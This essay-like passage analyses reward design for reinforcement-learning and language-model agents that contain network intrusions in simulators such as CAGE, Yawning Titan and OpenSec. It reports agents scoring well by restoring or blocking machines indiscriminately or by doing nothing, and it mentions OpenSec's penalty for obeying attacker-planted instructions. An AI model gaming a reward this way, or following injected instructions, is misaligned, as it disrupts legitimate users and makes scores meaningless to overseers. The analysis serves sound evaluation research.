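Researchers study containment mostly in simulated networks, because a policy makes too many mistakes during training to be used on a real one. The best-known simulations come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe the second challenge, CAGE 2, in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. In CAGE 2, an agent defends a factory's network against an attacker who starts on an employee's machine, moves through the company's servers and tries to disrupt the operational server that keeps the factory running. The defender can't remove the attacker from that first machine. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* that this restriction rules out trivial defenses.

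At each step the defender takes one action. It can inspect a machine, set up a decoy service, remove an intruder who hasn't yet gained full control, or restore a machine to a clean state. The reward for the step is

reward = −0.1 × H − S − R − 10 × D

H is the number of ordinary machines the attacker fully controls, not counting the first one, and S is the number of servers. R is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) explain that restoration is penalized because it disrupts legitimate users. The penalty is the same for every machine, healthy or compromised.

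One restoration therefore carries the same penalty as leaving the attacker in control of a server for one step, or of an ordinary machine for ten steps. Ten restorations carry the same penalty as one step of disruption at the factory.

These penalties imply a threshold for acting. Suppose n steps remain, the attacker would otherwise keep the machine until the end, and we ignore the chance of the attack spreading. Restoring a server that is compromised with probability p avoids an average penalty of p × n but incurs a penalty of 1, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/n. With 50 steps left, the threshold is 2% for a server and 20% for an ordinary machine. In the last ten steps, restoring an ordinary machine is never worthwhile, even when the attacker certainly controls it. The thresholds rise as the simulation nears its end, but a real company's willingness to interrupt a server wouldn't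 depend on that.

CAGE 2 does test restraint, because one of its three attackers, called Sleep, does nothing. Almost every submitted agent earned the maximum score of zero against it without restoring anything. But this test is easy. Kiely and colleagues note that nothing in the network changes when both sides sleep, so there is no legitimate change for the defender to mistake for an attack. Restoring machines indiscriminately also works poorly against active attackers. In results that *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reproduces, a trained agent clearly beat a baseline whose only action was to restore.

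### Simple rewards against detailed ones

Other simulators use different reward values, with no better justification. In Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract simulator, the agent loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 for isolating one, and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. It is penalized for compromised machines only when the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Under these terms alone, an agent could earn 0.5 per step by doing nothing while an attacker holds 15 of 50 machines. The full reward has other terms, but *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) calls the reward's values arbitrary.

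The reward for an action can even change sign from one design to another. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) started from an expert's reward function that subtracted 20 for placing a decoy. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a more proactive defender, and one of the resulting reward functions added 20 for the same action.

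Bates and colleagues asked whether agents need such detailed rewards. They first had to fix a gap in the usual scoring. Simulators typically calculate the reward at the end of each step, so if the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Their ground-truth score counts these brief compromises:

ground-truth score = the larger of (compromised machines during the step) and (compromised machines at its end)

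If three machines are compromised mid-step and two at the end, the score is 3. The mid-step and end-of-step counts can differ greatly. In one Yawning Titan setting, agents earned a perfect 100 points in 100 steps, even though the attacker broke into a machine in about 90 of them.

The researchers trained agents in Yawning Titan on networks of 2 to 50 machines, with 25 training runs for each setting. The attacker attacked in 90% of steps, and every attack succeeded. The table's second column shows the average ground-truth score, where lower is better, across every network size and three ways of ordering the two sides' moves. The last column covers only the setting in which the attacker moves first.

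| Reward for each step | Compromised machines | Restorations in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 100 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 100 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 81 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 88 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 68 |

Agents trained on the two best rewards, both simple, let the attacker hold less than half as many machines as agents trained on the detailed rewards. But when the attacker moved first, the agents trained on the two simple rewards restored a machine at every step. The attacker was idle in about ten of the 100 steps, so about ten restorations hit a healthy machine. Neither the ground-truth score nor the reward counts this as a fault. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, agents trained on the second reward hardly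 restored anything, but only because decoys were a better alternative. They placed one in 99 of 100 steps.

The worst reward in the table penalizes only total disaster. As the defender improves, disasters become rarer and it has less to learn from, much as GRPO learns nothing when all the rewards in a group are equal. Bates and colleagues saw the same weakness in a corrected version of CAGE 2. Agents penalized only when the attacker disrupted the operational server suffered 4.93 disruptions per episode, more than agents trained on any other reward.

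The other results in CAGE 2 were mixed. The simple reward in the next table is 1 for each clean step with the attacker still confined to the employees' part of the network.

| Average per 100-step episode | Simple reward | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations | 66 | 86 |
| Restorations of employees' machines | 63 | 16 |
| Attacker gains full control of a company server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
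| Attacker gains full control of the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The agents trained on the simple reward restored fewer machines, even though restoring carried no penalty. They kept the attacker away from most servers but allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the most important server. Bates and colleagues suggest that better-tuned training might solve this. They also suggest that the standard reward may encourage agents to sacrifice company servers to keep the attacker busy, which they think no real defender could accept.

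I would be cautious about blaming the standard reward for its agents' 86 restorations.

 

The penalties for those restorations alone came to 86 points an episode, while the best agents in the original competition lost only 11 to 14 points in total against the same attacker. The corrected simulator isn't identical to the original, but a gap this wide suggests that these agents had not learned to maximize the standard reward. Bates and colleagues used default training settings, so the comparison may reflect which reward is easier to learn from more than which behavior each reward favors.

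### Charging for the work that users lose

A fixed penalty for restoring a machine is a proxy for the work its users lose. Participants in the workshop that Hicks and colleagues summarize warned that without simulated users, an agent may learn to defend well while seriously disrupting normal traffic. CAGE 4, a later challenge, includes simulated users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), its defenders lose points when users can't reach what they need, whether an attacker caused the outage or the defenders did by blocking a network or restoring a machine.

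In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found that the simulator deducts one point for every restoration, in addition to the penalties listed in the challenge's published reward tables. Comments in the code describe this as a penalty for downtime, so defenders can lose points twice for the same interruption. For KEEP, one of the two leading defenders, the unlisted penalty made up 41.4% of all points lost. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were correct.

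The penalty can also apply to restorations that never happen. A restoration takes five steps, and the simulator discards any new instruction to an agent that is still busy but applies the penalty anyway. The other leading defender, H-MARL Expert, normally avoids sending such instructions. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check, its average score fell from −136 to −282, although the actions carried out on the network were the same. A policy trained on this score would partly be learning to avoid penalties for instructions that have no effect.

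### Why blocking more earned more in OpenSec

CAGE agents choose from a fixed menu of moves on an abstract network. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests language models on tasks closer to a SOC's work. The agent has 15 steps in which it reads logs, emails and alerts, and can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset an account. Meanwhile, the attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out of the network.

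The reward has four parts:

- Identifying the attack earns 1 for each correct detail and loses 0.5 for each one left unknown.
- Containment earns 1 for each correct action and loses 0.5 for each wrong one, up to a cap for each category.
- Obeying instructions that the attacker has planted in an email or log loses 2.
- Every step loses 0.1.

There is no penalty for failing to contain the attack. Suppose the agent thinks a laptop belongs to the attack with probability p. Isolating it has an expected reward of

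p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.5

The expected reward is positive when p is above one third. After the penalties reach the cap, another wrong action loses nothing and a right one still earns 1, so isolating the laptop has an expected reward of p, which is positive at any probability above zero. If the action uses an extra step, the thresholds rise to 40% before the cap and 10% after it.

Barnes explains that the reward penalizes wrong containment more than inaction so that agents won't contain targets indiscriminately. The listed penalties do follow that order, but an agent that doesn't contain a real target also gives up a reward of 1, which is twice the penalty for a wrong block. Barnes also acknowledges that a model can score highly by trying every available action.

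Four models each played 40 episodes.

| Model | Average reward | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% |

Sonnet 4.5 made wrong containments in the fewest episodes but earned the lowest reward, while GPT-5.2 made them in the most episodes and earned the second-highest. Much of the difference in wrong containments comes from how often the models contained anything. Among episodes with any containment, 72% of Sonnet 4.5's included a wrong one, compared with 70% for DeepSeek 3.2 and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have replaced all four in the table, so it is better evidence about the reward than about what current AI agents can do.

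Barnes also trained a small Qwen model on the four parts of the reward, using a variant of GRPO. After training, the model made a wrong containment in 70% of episodes and a correct one in 47.5%. Barnes gives no figures for the model before training, so the experiment can't show whether training made the model worse, but it clearly didn't produce restraint.

Every OpenSec episode contains an attack, so an agent that always isolates something is never entirely wrong to act, and the test can't show what it would do when there is no attack. *SecRespond* (2026), a newer benchmark, has the same limitation. It gave 23 models the disks and alerts of ten compromised cloud machines, so it didn't test whether a model would leave a healthy machine alone. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten.

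### Repairing the reward

A made-up example can show what each repair would do. Suppose an episode with an attack has 12 suspicious targets, of which four belong to the attacker and eight are harmless. An attack-free episode has only the eight harmless ones. Compare three policies:

- "Block everything" contains every suspicious target.
- "Investigate first" contains three of the attacker's four targets and one harmless one. In attack-free episodes, it contains one harmless target every ten episodes.
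- "Never act" contains nothing.

This example uses OpenSec's point values for containment and assumes that the cap limits the penalty to 1 point per episode. Blocking everything earns 4 − 1 = 3 points, and investigating first earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The table shows how the average reward changes under different rules.

| Rules | Block everything | Investigate first | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every episode, capped penalty | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
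| Attack in half of episodes, capped penalty | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Attack in half of episodes, no cap | −2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Attack in 1 episode in 100, no cap | −4.0 | −0.02 | 0 |

Adding attack-free episodes is enough to put the investigating policy ahead, and removing the cap makes its lead much larger. But when only one episode in 100 contains an attack, a policy that never acts scores highest. Stopping an attack earns only a few points, so these rare bonuses no longer outweigh the penalties for occasional wrong blocks.

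The next repair is to penalize lost service in a single unit, whether the agent or the attacker causes the loss. Suppose employees lose two hours of work for each target the agent contains, harmless or not, and eventually lose 100 hours for each attacker's target it leaves alone. In an episode with an attack, blocking everything loses 24 hours, investigating first loses 108 and never acting loses 400. Without an attack, the same strategies lose 16, 0.2 and 0 hours.

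| Average hours lost per episode | Block everything | Investigate first | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in half of episodes | 20 | 54 | 200 |
| Attack in 1 episode in 100 | 16 | 1.3 | 4 |

With these reward values, containing a target is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it belongs to the attacker. When half of the episodes contain attacks, 20% of suspicious targets belong to the attacker, so blocking everything is a sensible policy. When only one episode in 100 contains an attack, 0.5% of them do, and the same policy wastes 16 hours per episode. Developers who train on a balanced mix therefore need to give attack-free episodes more weight, in this example 99 times as much as episodes with attacks.

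The result also depends on the penalty for a missed target. If the penalty is more than about 1,580 hours instead of 100, blocking everything scores best even when attacks are rare. Removing the cap and adding quiet episodes can't establish how much damage an attack would do.

The attack-free episodes also need harmless activity that looks like an attack, or agents will pass them as easily as they passed CAGE 2's Sleep test. Hicks and colleagues recommend simulated users whose behavior includes harmless oddities that interfere with detection. The penalty for lost service should apply even when no simulated user tries to reach the machine. Otherwise, an agent can switch off a backup server without losing reward. The penalty should also reflect the services actually lost rather than a flat average, since a single mistake by real security software has disabled thousands of machines.

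### What a live network can measure

Part of this reward would work outside a simulator. A company can count failed logins, unreachable services and hours of downtime, and it can usually trace them to a particular block. But it can't observe the harm the block prevented. A reward built only from what the company can measure would therefore penalize every containment and give no credit for stopping an attack, so the best policy would be never to act.

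The ground-truth score of Bates and colleagues isn't available on a live network either, because it requires knowing exactly which machines the attacker controls at every moment. They propose it only for training and evaluation in simulators. Defenders of a live network would have to investigate whether each contained target belonged to an attacker, which raises all the labeling difficulties of triage.

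Developers can test for some of the disruption before it happens. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes trying each containment action on a digital twin, a simplified copy of the network, to see whether it would cause further failures. The agent must also write a script that reverses the action. A quick reversal limits the disruption from a wrong block, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. If someone has recorded that the payroll system depends on a server, the twin can show that isolating the server would stop payroll, but it can't show whether an intruder is on the server.

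Experience with real networks is still limited. Hicks and colleagues mention a UK defense program that had some success moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, though it took substantial engineering. Rice and colleagues know of no production system whose containment policy came from reinforcement learning.
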